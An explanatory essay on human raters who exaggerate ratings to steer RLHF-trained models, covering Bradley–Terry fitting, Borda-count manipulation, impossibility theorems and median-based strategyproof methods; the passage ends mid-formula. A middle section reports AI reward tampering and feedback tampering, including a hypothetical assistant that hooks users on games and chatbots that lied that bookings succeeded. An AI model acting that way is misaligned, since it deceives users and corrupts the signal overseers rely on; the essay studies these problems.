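# Well-intentioned strategic feedback: when human raters exaggerate to steer an AI model

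## How ratings train a model, and when a rating is strategic

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments of their answers. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user, either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. The operator, meaning the organisation that collects the ratings and trains the model, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those raters favoured and fewer like those they marked down. This process depends on raters reporting what they think, an assumption that operators mostly leave unstated.

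Feedback is truthful when it matches the rater's own judgment on the question asked. A rater who knows that ratings shape the model may instead give strategic feedback, choosing a rating for its expected effect on the model even if it departs from that judgment.

Raters who exaggerate often mean well. For example, a rater might read an answer about a common painkiller that gives the right dose but leaves out that people with liver disease should take less. She finds this mildly careless, a 2 on a scale from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("dangerous"), but marks it 5 because she wants the model to become more cautious about medicines. She may be right about how cautious the model should be, but the operator now has a rating that doesn't reflect her opinion of the answer.

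### From ratings to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the operator trains a language model to follow requests. Next, the operator collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the operator adjusts the language model towards the answers that scored highest.

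In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used these steps at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a raw text predictor, into a model called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

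RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Operators can train a model on automatic checks when a program can verify the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision for answers that can't be checked automatically: preferences between answers, and rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. Whether an answer is suitably cautious about medicines is one of the things a program can't check. Operators can also collect scores and comparisons together. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, three to five annotators worked on each task. They scored each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose between two answers.

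Training needs a number for every answer, including answers no rater has seen. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on the score gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore describes the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that when the operator pools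 many raters, the fit also behaves much like a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters give numerical scores, the operator can skip Bradley–Terry and train the reward model to predict those scores directly.

A numerical score is truthful if it matches the rater's judgment on the scale defined in the instructions, so the painkiller answer gets a 2. A comparison is truthful if the rater names the answer she finds better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formalize this by giving each rater her own reward function. Her labels are truthful if they are random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula with her own scores in it. A strategic rater draws her labels from the same formula with manipulated scores.

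Under this definition, a rater can exaggerate even on a form that offers only "A" or "B". Suppose she compares 100 pairs, each with a cautious answer and a slightly careless one. Judging honestly, she would pick the cautious answer in 73 pairs and the careless one in the other 27, perhaps because it is clearer. The fitted gap from her labels alone would be about 1. If she misreports 22 of those 27 close calls, she picks the cautious answer 95 times and the fitted gap rises to about 2.9, although she has not marked any answer as dangerous.

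The last training step magnifies the difference. Operators usually maximise the average reward score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting from the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows that the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score, and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 0.5 and the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained on the honest labels gives the cautious answer about 88% of the time. A model trained on the exaggerated labels gives it 99.7% of the time, so the answer she thought slightly worse almost never appears. Real training only approximates this ideal, and other raters would dilute her labels.

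She also has little control over what the model learns, because a label shows which answer won, or how badly one scored, but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters. Training on those rankings raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, although GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself. Human raters who labelled the same kind of data also tended to prefer answers with the word. The painkiller rater wants warnings about liver disease, but her 5 could just as well lower the score of any answer that states a dose, producing a model that tells people to ask a pharmacist.

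### Telling the motives apart

A 5 on the painkiller answer can come about in several ways.

| Motive | What the rater thinks of the answer | Why she marks it 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence exaggeration | Mildly careless | She expects other raters to mark it 1 and wants more weight against them |
| Teaching exaggeration | Mildly careless | She expects the model to improve faster or more reliably from a strong signal |
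| Low effort | No real opinion | She clicks through without reading |
| Honest disagreement | Dangerous | She reports her view, which other raters do not share |
| Honest error | Dangerous | She has misread the dose |
| Sabotage | Anything at all | She wants the trained model to work badly |

Influence exaggeration and teaching exaggeration both fit the rater in the example, and she may not know which one motivates her. If she were the only rater, she would have no reason for influence exaggeration, because there would be nobody to outweigh. She might still exaggerate to teach, and would lose that reason only if she came to believe that the model would treat a 2 as a 2 and correct itself by the right amount. Experiments on human teachers can probe that belief. The difference matters to the operator because changing how ratings are combined does little about a rater who thinks the model learns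 slowly, whereas explaining how training handles a 2 might help.

An outsider can easily mistake honest disagreement for exaggeration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives a similar example, that people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical domain but dislike it in casual conversation. A nurse who has seen painkillers cause liver failure may sincerely think the omission is dangerous. If so, her rating of 5 is truthful however far it is from the average, but an operator who discards extreme ratings will remove it.

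Sabotage is also strategic, because the rater chooses the report for its effect. Casper and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that malicious annotators can slip poisonous examples into the data. Well-meaning raters differ from saboteurs in their aim, but people can disagree about whether an aim is good. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of raters who misreport to amplify particular biases and reinforce narratives they favour. Many such people would say they were improving the model. In their mathematical analysis, Kleine Buening and colleagues take each rater's wishes as given, so a kind motive and a partisan one can produce exactly the same labels.

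Existing checks on data quality look mainly for the other problems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort ratings into four kinds: answers from people with no real opinion, opinions that people construct on the spot, artifacts of the questionnaire, and genuine preferences. Their main tool is consistency, since a person with a settled view should answer equivalent questions the same way. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But the painkiller rater would pass this check, because she marks every such omission 5 and so looks like someone with a genuine preference. She does have one, but it is about the model, and her rating was supposed to be about the answer.

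Consistency checks also cannot detect when raters interpret the same word differently, a possibility Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one rater takes "dangerous" to mean "could hurt somebody somewhere", she may give steady 5s without being strategic, and better instructions would help.

### Reward tampering, and how far the comparison goes

Strategic rating differs from reward tampering, in which the AI system itself corrupts the training signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent, an AI system that acts to collect reward. A program computes the reward from the information it receives, and often a person can update the program. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on this process, so that the reward no longer tracks the intended task. The agent can interfere with the program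 itself or with the information that goes into it. Anthropic, the AI company, compares reward tampering to a person hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) write that a better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but that tampering may instead call for more secure software and hardware, as well as protection of the feedback that trains the reward model.

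Everitt and colleagues give an exact criterion for tampering with the reward function. The user assumes certain conditions and hopes that, under them, the reward function in use will match the intended one. The agent tampers when it causes one of those conditions to fail. In their toy example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Passing the user corrects it, and stepping on certain squares also changes it. The user assumes that the agent will not avoid the user or step on those squares. An agent that simply maximises reward sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

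Feedback tampering, the kind of tampering closest to rating, occurs when an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as "influencing users that train a learned reward model." *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because the user's wishes then become easier to predict and satisfy, which raises the ratings. Similar behaviour has since appeared in experiments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes chatbots that learned harmful behaviour from training on exploitable user feedback, including one that lied to users by saying their bookings had succeeded.

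One part of this applies directly to raters. The operator assumes that each rater reports her own judgment, but the painkiller rater doesn't, so her ratings no longer measure what the operator thinks they measure. Her case also fits the formal model of Kumar and colleagues, who, in their assistant example, treat any gap between a user's reported and idealised preferences as corruption of the feedback.

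The analogy is weaker in other respects. The tampering agent collects the reward it corrupts, while the rater receives no reward from the reward model and cares only about the behaviour it produces. More importantly, the agent on the grid has no say in whether diamonds are better than rocks, but the rater may be one of the people whose wishes the signal should express. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the wider population, and call a model optimal when it maximises the raters' average satisfaction. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". On either account, a rater who exaggerates distorts a measure of preferences that should include her own.

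How much this excuses her depends on her role. A contractor hired to apply the operator's written safety policy is there mainly to measure answers against it, so she has little claim to shape the result by her own wishes. A patient rating medical answers for a model that patients will use has a much stronger claim. Even then, influence exaggeration takes weight away from other patients with an equal claim, whereas teaching exaggeration by a sole rater does not.

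"Reward tampering by humans" is therefore an analogy, and no author appears to use the term for raters. Everitt and colleagues do mention humans, but as recipients of reward, in examples involving drugs and brain electrodes. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study this kind of rater, call the behavior strategic misreporting.

### The operator's problem

Strategic misreporting is a problem of incentives. The operator wants labels that are informative about the answers. The rater wants any payment on offer, but she may also have a stake in the outcome, meaning the value she places on how the trained model behaves, apart from payment. The operator sees her labels but not the judgment behind them. Economists call the design of rules for such situations mechanism design. Rawat applies the idea to RLHF, treating it as a mechanism through which operators elicit feedback from people who may be inattentive,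 strategic or ideologically motivated. In the formal model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the rater judges the trained model by her own reward function and chooses the labels that lead to the best result by that measure.

If the operator knew that she always added three points, it could subtract them. But it does not know, and a 5 from her looks the same as a 5 from the sincere nurse. Discounting every 5 would also weaken the warnings about serious errors, and raters who heard about the discount could respond by using 5 even more freely. Because 5 is the top of the scale, once the mildly careless answer gets a 5, an answer that recommends a lethal dose can get nothing higher, and no later correction can recover the difference from the ratings alone. This works against the rater too, since she presumably wants the model to avoid the lethal answer most of all.

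One rater can supply a noticeable share of the training feedback. If the 40 InstructGPT contractors had split the ranking work evenly, each would have handled about 800 prompts, or one-fortieth of the data. On a task with three raters, as in part of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, each supplies a third of the judgments. A contractor with strong views on medicines could supply a large share of the evidence on that subject. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgments. That screening would not stop someone from rating accurately during the test and exaggerating afterwards.

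Even when all raters are truthful, the person who assigns their work can steer the model, and that person may also have a stake in the outcome. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, left every rating untouched and changed only who rated what, using people's past ratings to guess who would rate which items high or low. In one test, with 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos, choosing raters this way raised the trained model's hazard scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, or lowered them by 3.5, without changing each person's workload or the number of raters per video. The share of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points or fell by 9.

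Raters with no stake in the model would have no reason to exaggerate, but if they were paid a flat fee, they would also have little reason to read carefully. An operator who hired only such people would be replacing strategic 5s with the careless ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues want to filter out. The raters who know most about medicines, and take the most trouble over a missing warning, are likely to be the ones who care what the model tells people.

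## Theory: why exaggeration can pay a rater

A rater who cares what the model does gains from exaggerating only if it moves the model toward what she wants. That depends on how the operator combines the ratings. The simplest method is to average them.

### Averaged scores

Suppose an operator asks five raters how cautious a model should be about medicines, on a scale from 0 to 10, and trains the model to match their average answer. Four raters want a 6 and the fifth wants a 1. If all five answer honestly, the average is 5, so the fifth rater has pulled the model one point towards her own view.

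Once the raters consider the result, the four find 5 too low, so each has a reason to report more than 6. The fifth finds 5 too high, so she reports 0. They can settle at reports of 7.5 from each of the four and 0 from the fifth, which average to 6. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can get a result she likes better by changing only her own report. The four already have exactly the model they wanted, and the fifth would like a lower number but cannot report below 0.

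Any reports from the four that add up to 30 also form an equilibrium, and they all produce a 6. An average below 6 can't be an equilibrium, because each of the four would want to raise their report until it reached 10, and four 10s bring the average to at least 8. An average above 6 can't be one either, because all five would want to lower their reports to 0, which would bring the average to 0. So when everyone exaggerates, the fifth rater loses all her influence, and the operator gets the same model as if it had never hired her.

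Exaggeration doesn't always favour the larger group. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, two raters want a 6 and three want a 1. The honest average is 3. If the two exaggerate to 10 and the three to 0, the average rises to 4. The smaller group gains because each of its members can raise their rating by four points, while each member of the larger group can lower theirs by only one. The operator's choice of endpoints for the scale can therefore determine which group benefits.

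Averages of this kind arise whenever an operator fits a reward model to numerical scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a predictor to numbers, converges on each answer's average score across raters. They consider this an advantage because an average reflects how strongly people feel. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the grant badly. With averaged scores, a few very high ratings can outweigh many mildly low ones and keep the information in.

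But a 10 from a desperate student looks the same as a 10 from someone who is exaggerating, so the property that protects the poorer students also rewards exaggeration. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In the medicines example, raters have a reason to limit their exaggeration because they can overshoot. If all four had reported 10, the model would have ended up at 8, which is further from 6 than the honest average was. But raters usually score answers rather than name their ideal model. If there are two answers and the model will favour the one with the higher average, a rater who slightly prefers the first has no reason not to score them 10 and 0.

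### Comparisons and the Borda count

Raters can exaggerate even when they compare responses instead of scoring them, by misreporting close calls. Pooled comparisons also amount to a vote, and people can vote strategically.

An and Du point out that Bradley–Terry fitting behaves much like a Borda count. They rely on a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who study raters who disagree and define an answer's Borda count as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem states that one answer gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

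The theorem assumes that the operator has unlimited comparisons and draws every pair equally often. It also assumes that the fit can give each answer any score, without the limits of a real neural network, and that the fit includes a penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the score of an answer that never loses would grow without end.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, restate the theorem in a slightly more general form. The operator may draw some answers more often than others, provided that the Borda count weights them the same way. Their proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can improve the predictions, and this requires that for every answer y

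average over z of P(rater prefers y to z) = average over z of exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

where z runs over the alternatives. The left side is the Borda count of y. The right side goes up whenever r(y) goes up, so the two must put the answers in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry themselves, long before anybody trained a chatbot with it.

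Voting theorists know that the Borda count can give voters a reason to misreport, and Siththaranjan and colleagues then apply this fact to raters. In a small example, three raters prefer A to B and B to C (A > B > C), and two others hold B > A > C. Each rater judges all three pairs, so the operator collects 15 labels.

| What the raters report | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
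| All five report honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two report B > C > A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The two report B > C > A and the three report A > C > B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

With honest labels, A has 8 wins and B has 7. If the two raters who favour B move A to the bottom of their lists, A loses two of its wins over C, and B wins 7 to 6. The two raters lie only about A against C, where all five actually prefer A. Their labels for A against B are truthful, and that is the only pair on which the raters' true preferences differ, so an operator who looked for strategic labels only among such pairs would find none.

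Fitting Bradley–Terry to the manipulated labels puts B about 0.3 points above A. The reward model then predicts that raters choose B over A 58% of the time, although three of the five labels on that pair went to A. The lie raises B's share of the trained model's answers from 31% to 63%, and C's from almost nothing to 3%, if the three answers start out equally likely and β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is still 0.5. If the other three raters retaliate by burying B in the same way, A wins again, but C, which everyone thinks is the worst answer, comes second, one win behind.

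Manipulators can change the result more easily when the pool contains more weak answers. Suppose eight of ten college chatbot users prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, two low-income users prefer one that includes it, and all ten rank four other answers below both. With honest labels, the answer without the grant wins 48 to 42. If the two low-income users place it last, it loses 42 to 40. With nine weak answers in the pool, one user in ten could overturn the preference of the other nine. The low-income users have a sympathetic motive. Each person gets one vote on each pair however much the grant matters to her, and ranking the rival answer last is one of the few ways to show that it matters a lot.

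All this assumes that each rater labels every pair, which real raters seldom do. The choice of pairs also affects the result. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a case in which majority preferences form a cycle, and finds that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. If the operator in the five-rater example had never asked about A against C, nobody could have lied about it. Raters who choose what to compare can also use that choice to steer the model. An and Du expect contributors who understand the rule to influence the result through both their labels and the comparisons they supply.

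Some operators collect several labels on each pair and fit the model only to the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The lie in the example then fails, because A still beats both B and C by three to two. One might therefore hope that the right voting rule would remove the incentive to lie altogether.

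### Why no rule is safe for every group of raters

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because the only way to lie is to vote for the option you like less. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers any rule that always picks a single winner, lets voters rank the options in any order, and has at least three possible winners. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

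Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to RLHF. In their model, each answer has a list of features, such as how many warnings it contains or how brief it is. Each rater has a weight for every feature, and her reward from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. A strategic rater picks false weights and labels as if they were hers. Given enough labels, the operator recovers those false weights accurately, so collecting more data doesn't help.

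They first show that raters can manipulate existing methods for handling disagreement. One of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is meant to find the model with the highest total reward across raters. Suppose one rater values only warnings and another values only brevity. Answer A contains 0.5 units of each, and answer B contains 0.75 units of warnings and no brevity. With honest labels, A has a total of 1 and B has a total of 0.75, so the operator's model gives A, which is worth 0.5 to the first rater. If she labels as if she hated brevity as much as she likes warnings, A appears to be worth nothing to her. A's total then falls to 0.5, so the model gives B, which is worth 0.75 to her.

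Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, aims to protect minorities by maximising the reward of whichever rater does worst. This gives raters a reason to appear badly off, so the same lie works here too. Suppose the second rater now gives warnings and brevity a weight of 0.5 each. With honest labels, the method chooses A, because A gives both raters 0.5 while B would leave the second rater with 0.375. If the first rater pretends to hate brevity, A appears to give her nothing, and the method switches to B.

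In both examples the liar gains 0.25. The other rater loses 0.5 in the first and 0.125 in the second, so the damage is limited. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one rater ruins the result for everyone else. In a version with round numbers, four raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the fifth cares only about a friendly tone. Answer A has almost 10 units of accuracy. Answer B has 0.1 units of friendliness and slightly more than 10 units of something nobody cares about, such as semicolons. If everyone reports honestly, A is worth about 40 in total and B is worth 0.1.

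The fifth rater now labels as if she cared only about semicolons, with a weight of 4, the highest the method allows. This raises B's total just above A's, so B wins. She gains 0.1, while the other four raters lose a combined 40. Making the trace of friendliness smaller can bring the group's true total arbitrarily close to zero.

The case is contrived, and it depends on the four honest raters reporting weights well below the limit while the fifth uses all of it. An operator who rescaled everyone's weights to the same size would block this particular lie, because A would then win by about 40 to 10. But any method that blocks every such lie must lose a lot of welfare in some cases, where welfare is the raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the welfare that the best model would have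 achieved. That is 20% with five raters, and it would be 2.5% with the 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT. The version of the paper published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps this bound and presents it as a worst case.

The proof turns elections into rating problems. Each option becomes an answer with a feature of its own, and each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method that did better than the bound would also be a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it would have to be a dictatorship. But a dictatorship can't do better than the bound. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite, the dictatorship produces an answer worth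 1 in total when one worth almost k was available.

Choosing by lottery doesn't solve this problem. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. If raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice they like almost as much, a lottery over dictatorships never picks that second choice, and the two-option rules rarely do when there are enough options. Strategyproof methods can therefore miss the compromise that an operator with disagreeing raters would most want.

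If k is 1, the bound is zero, which fits the earlier observation that a sole rater has nobody to outweigh. For larger groups, some researchers avoid the bound by restricting the problem. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based method assumes that the operator can adjust each feature of the model independently.

### Lying about direction and lying about strength

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem differently and reaches a more encouraging result about ordinary RLHF. It considers a model that makes many separate choices between two options. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each rater's reward as a weighted sum of features. They also assume that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses each option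 with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

Under these assumptions, training on pooled labels leaves each rater, on average, exactly as well off as if the operator had answered every question by picking one of the raters at random and copying her choice.

Suppose first that raters are decisive, meaning each always picks the option she claims to prefer. On each question, a rater can then misstate only which option she prefers. If she does, the model gives the option she likes less whenever the draw falls on her. She can't gain from this on any question, so she does best by answering honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as raters become more decisive.

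If raters instead choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, how often a rater picks an option also conveys how strongly she prefers it, and she can overstate that strength. Suppose the rater who honestly picks the cautious answer in 73 of 100 pairs is one of five with equal weight, and the other four pick it 30% of the time. The trained model will give the cautious answer 38.6% of the time. If she picks it every time, the figure rises to 44%. She gains from this whatever the others report, and she can't overshoot, because she prefers the cautious answer and always wants the model to give it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting more exaggeration is always better for the rater, so she has no best report.

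Raters have the most room to exaggerate on close calls. A rater whose scores for two options differ by 1 can exaggerate by at most 27 percentage points. The limit falls to 5 points when the scores differ by 3, and to less than 1 point when they differ by 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a corresponding limit for the whole model, which shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

Lying about direction helped two raters in the Borda example but never helps here, because the operator uses the scores differently. Say that for those two raters B is worth 2, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. If the model faces each of the three pairs once and chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, their expected total is 4.4 with honest labels and 4.0 with the lie. The lie makes B beat A more often, but it also makes C win some of its contests, and they lose more from that than they gain from B. If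 the operator instead trains the model to choose among all three answers, with β at 0.5, the lie raises their expected reward from 1.31 to 1.60. With β at 1, which means weaker optimisation, they gain almost nothing, because C turns up in 11% of the answers.

So the more strongly the operator favours the top-scoring answer, the more a rater gains from this lie. The Borda example is probably the better guide for a chatbot that writes open-ended answers. The assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues suit a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They test that case, among others, with real data.

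Their result also depends on features that capture what raters care about. Perhaps the cautious rater picked the careless answer in 27 pairs because it was clearer. If the reward model can detect clarity, mislabelling those pairs misrepresents the direction of her preference, and she gets less clear answers as a result. If it can't, it has no way to distinguish among the 100 pairs, and her mislabelling only makes her preference for caution appear stronger.

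### What the theorems leave open about ordinary raters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners, some rater could gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't establish how common such situations are, how much the rater would gain, or whether she could recognise one. Ordinary raters would have trouble recognising one because they usually don't know how the operator combines their labels, and they don't see what the others reported.

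This matters a good deal for lies about direction. In the Borda example, the two raters had to know that A was B's main competitor and that C had no chance of winning. Suppose they were wrong about the other three raters, and two of those held A > C > B while one held C > A > B. Honest labels would give A seven wins and B and C four each. If the two raters instead report B > C > A, the answer they like least, C, comes first with six wins to A's five.

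Overstating the strength of a preference takes much less knowledge than burying a rival answer. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, it helps the rater whatever the other raters do, and a rater who scores two answers 10 and 0 doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the group either. An and Du describe annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, which seems right for burying a rival answer. But the painkiller rater who turns a 2 into a 5 needs only a vague idea that higher marks count for more. She can still misjudge how far to go, since she presumably doesn't want a model that refuses to discuss medicines at all.

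A rater gains less from exaggerating when the group is larger. On a 10-point scale, one of five raters can move the average by at most 2 points, and one of a thousand by at most 0.01. But clicking 5 takes no more effort than clicking 2, so even a tiny expected benefit makes exaggeration worthwhile unless the operator penalizes it.

The worst cases may also be rare in real groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a strategyproof rule that picks a rater at random and follows her wishes. In theory, it can lose nearly all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans mildly the other way. They then fitted preferences to people's actual choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible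 welfare, because that pattern of preferences didn't occur. This suggests that strategyproof rules often lose far less welfare than the worst-case bound. The result doesn't show how often raters could gain by exaggerating under the manipulable methods that operators actually use, and the fitted preferences may leave out what people feel most strongly about.

Voting rules don't always look better when tested on realistic cases. An and Du discuss work by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, who measured how often rules for electing several winners break desirable principles on real and simulated votes. Well-regarded classical rules seem to break them often. An and Du also caution against applying the classical impossibility theorems to RLHF too literally, because a language model has a vast range of possible answers, unlike an election with its short list of candidates, and the model changes while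 the operator is still collecting labels. They list manipulation by groups with limited information and limited reasoning ability as an open problem.

All these theorems also assume that each rater has definite preferences to report or misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, particularly for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. A rater who forms her opinion on the spot has no settled judgment to exaggerate. She might still come to want something from the model halfway through the task, but the theorems are of little help in predicting what she would do then.

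## Theory: aggregation rules and charges that reward honest ratings

An and Du list three things an operator can change when raters try to steer a model: the incentives it offers, how it samples feedback, and the rule it uses to combine the results. Most of the theory concerns incentives and combination rules. Some rules give an exaggerated report no more effect than an honest one, while others allow a rater extra influence but charge her for it.

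### The median on a single scale

Suppose five raters say how cautious a model should be about medicines, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. The operator trains the model to match the median, the middle report when all five are sorted, which is 5 if everyone is honest. The rater who wants a 7 would like a higher result, but if she reports 10 instead, the median is still 5. If the operator used the average, the same lie would raise the result from 5 to 5.6.

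She can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which lowers it. The two raters who want a 4 can't move it, and the two who want a 5 already have what they want.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a general test for strategyproof rules that goes back to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. For each rater, the other participants' reports must fix a menu of possible results, and the rule must give her the one she likes best. In the example, the others report 4, 4, 5 and 5, so the last rater can bring about any result from 4 to 5. She likes 5 best of these, and she gets it by honestly reporting 7.

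The argument assumes that each rater has one favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. A doctor who thinks a model should either answer medical questions fully or refuse them, and who considers a cautious, partial answer the worst option, doesn't meet this condition and might gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues trace the median result to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin.

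The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If two raters want a 6 and three want a 1, the median is 1, even if the two have far more to lose. The rule therefore limits the influence of a 10 from a desperate student as much as a 10 from someone who is exaggerating.

### From one scale to many features

A model has many features besides caution, and an operator could take a separate median for each. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that raters may be able to manipulate this rule, partly because the operator still has to turn the medians into a single model. In their framework, raters have weights for the features rather than ideal amounts, and the operator looks for the model that scores highest on the median weights.

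Suppose each answer has room for a warning or a worked example, but not both, and three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Weight on a warning | Weight on an example |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, the model gives examples, which are worth 2 to the first rater. If she claims a weight of 5 on warnings, the median for warnings rises from 3 to 5 and the model gives warnings, which are worth 3 to her. The combined value to all three raters falls from 10 to 9. Her lie works because there isn't room for both features, so a larger weight on warnings makes the model give them instead of examples.

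If answers had room for both the warning and the example, she would gain nothing by exaggerating. Both median weights are positive, so the model would include both features in full even if she turned a 3 into a 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the achievable models form a hyperrectangle, which is a box in many dimensions. This means that for every combination of average feature amounts within fixed limits, there is a model that has it. With plentiful data, their method is then a majority vote on each feature, over whether the model should have as much of it as possible or as little as possible.

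This is a strong assumption. Warnings make answers longer, and a model that refuses more dangerous requests is likely to refuse more harmless ones too. The assumption concerns averages over all questions, and these would still trade off against each other even though the model could be brief on one question and thorough on the next. But without some such restriction, any strategyproof method is subject to the 1/k bound on welfare.

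### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

An operator doesn't see the raters' weights and has to estimate them from noisy labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The operator takes four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights separately, using only her own labels.
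2. Build a confidence set around each fit, containing all the weights that her labels leave plausible.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for every rater and take the median on each feature. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by its welfare under the least favourable of those medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

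Suppose the data show that three raters' weights on warnings lie between 0.2 and 0.6, between −0.1 and 0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.4. The median could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Even the lowest possible median is positive, so the model should give as many warnings as it can. If the plausible medians for humour ran from −0.3 to 0.4, either a very funny model or a very solemn one could be a mistake. If humour is measured from −1 to 1, the model with the best worst case has a humour level of 0.

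The first guarantee limits what rater i can gain by labelling as if she had false weights:

gain from misreporting ≤ C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

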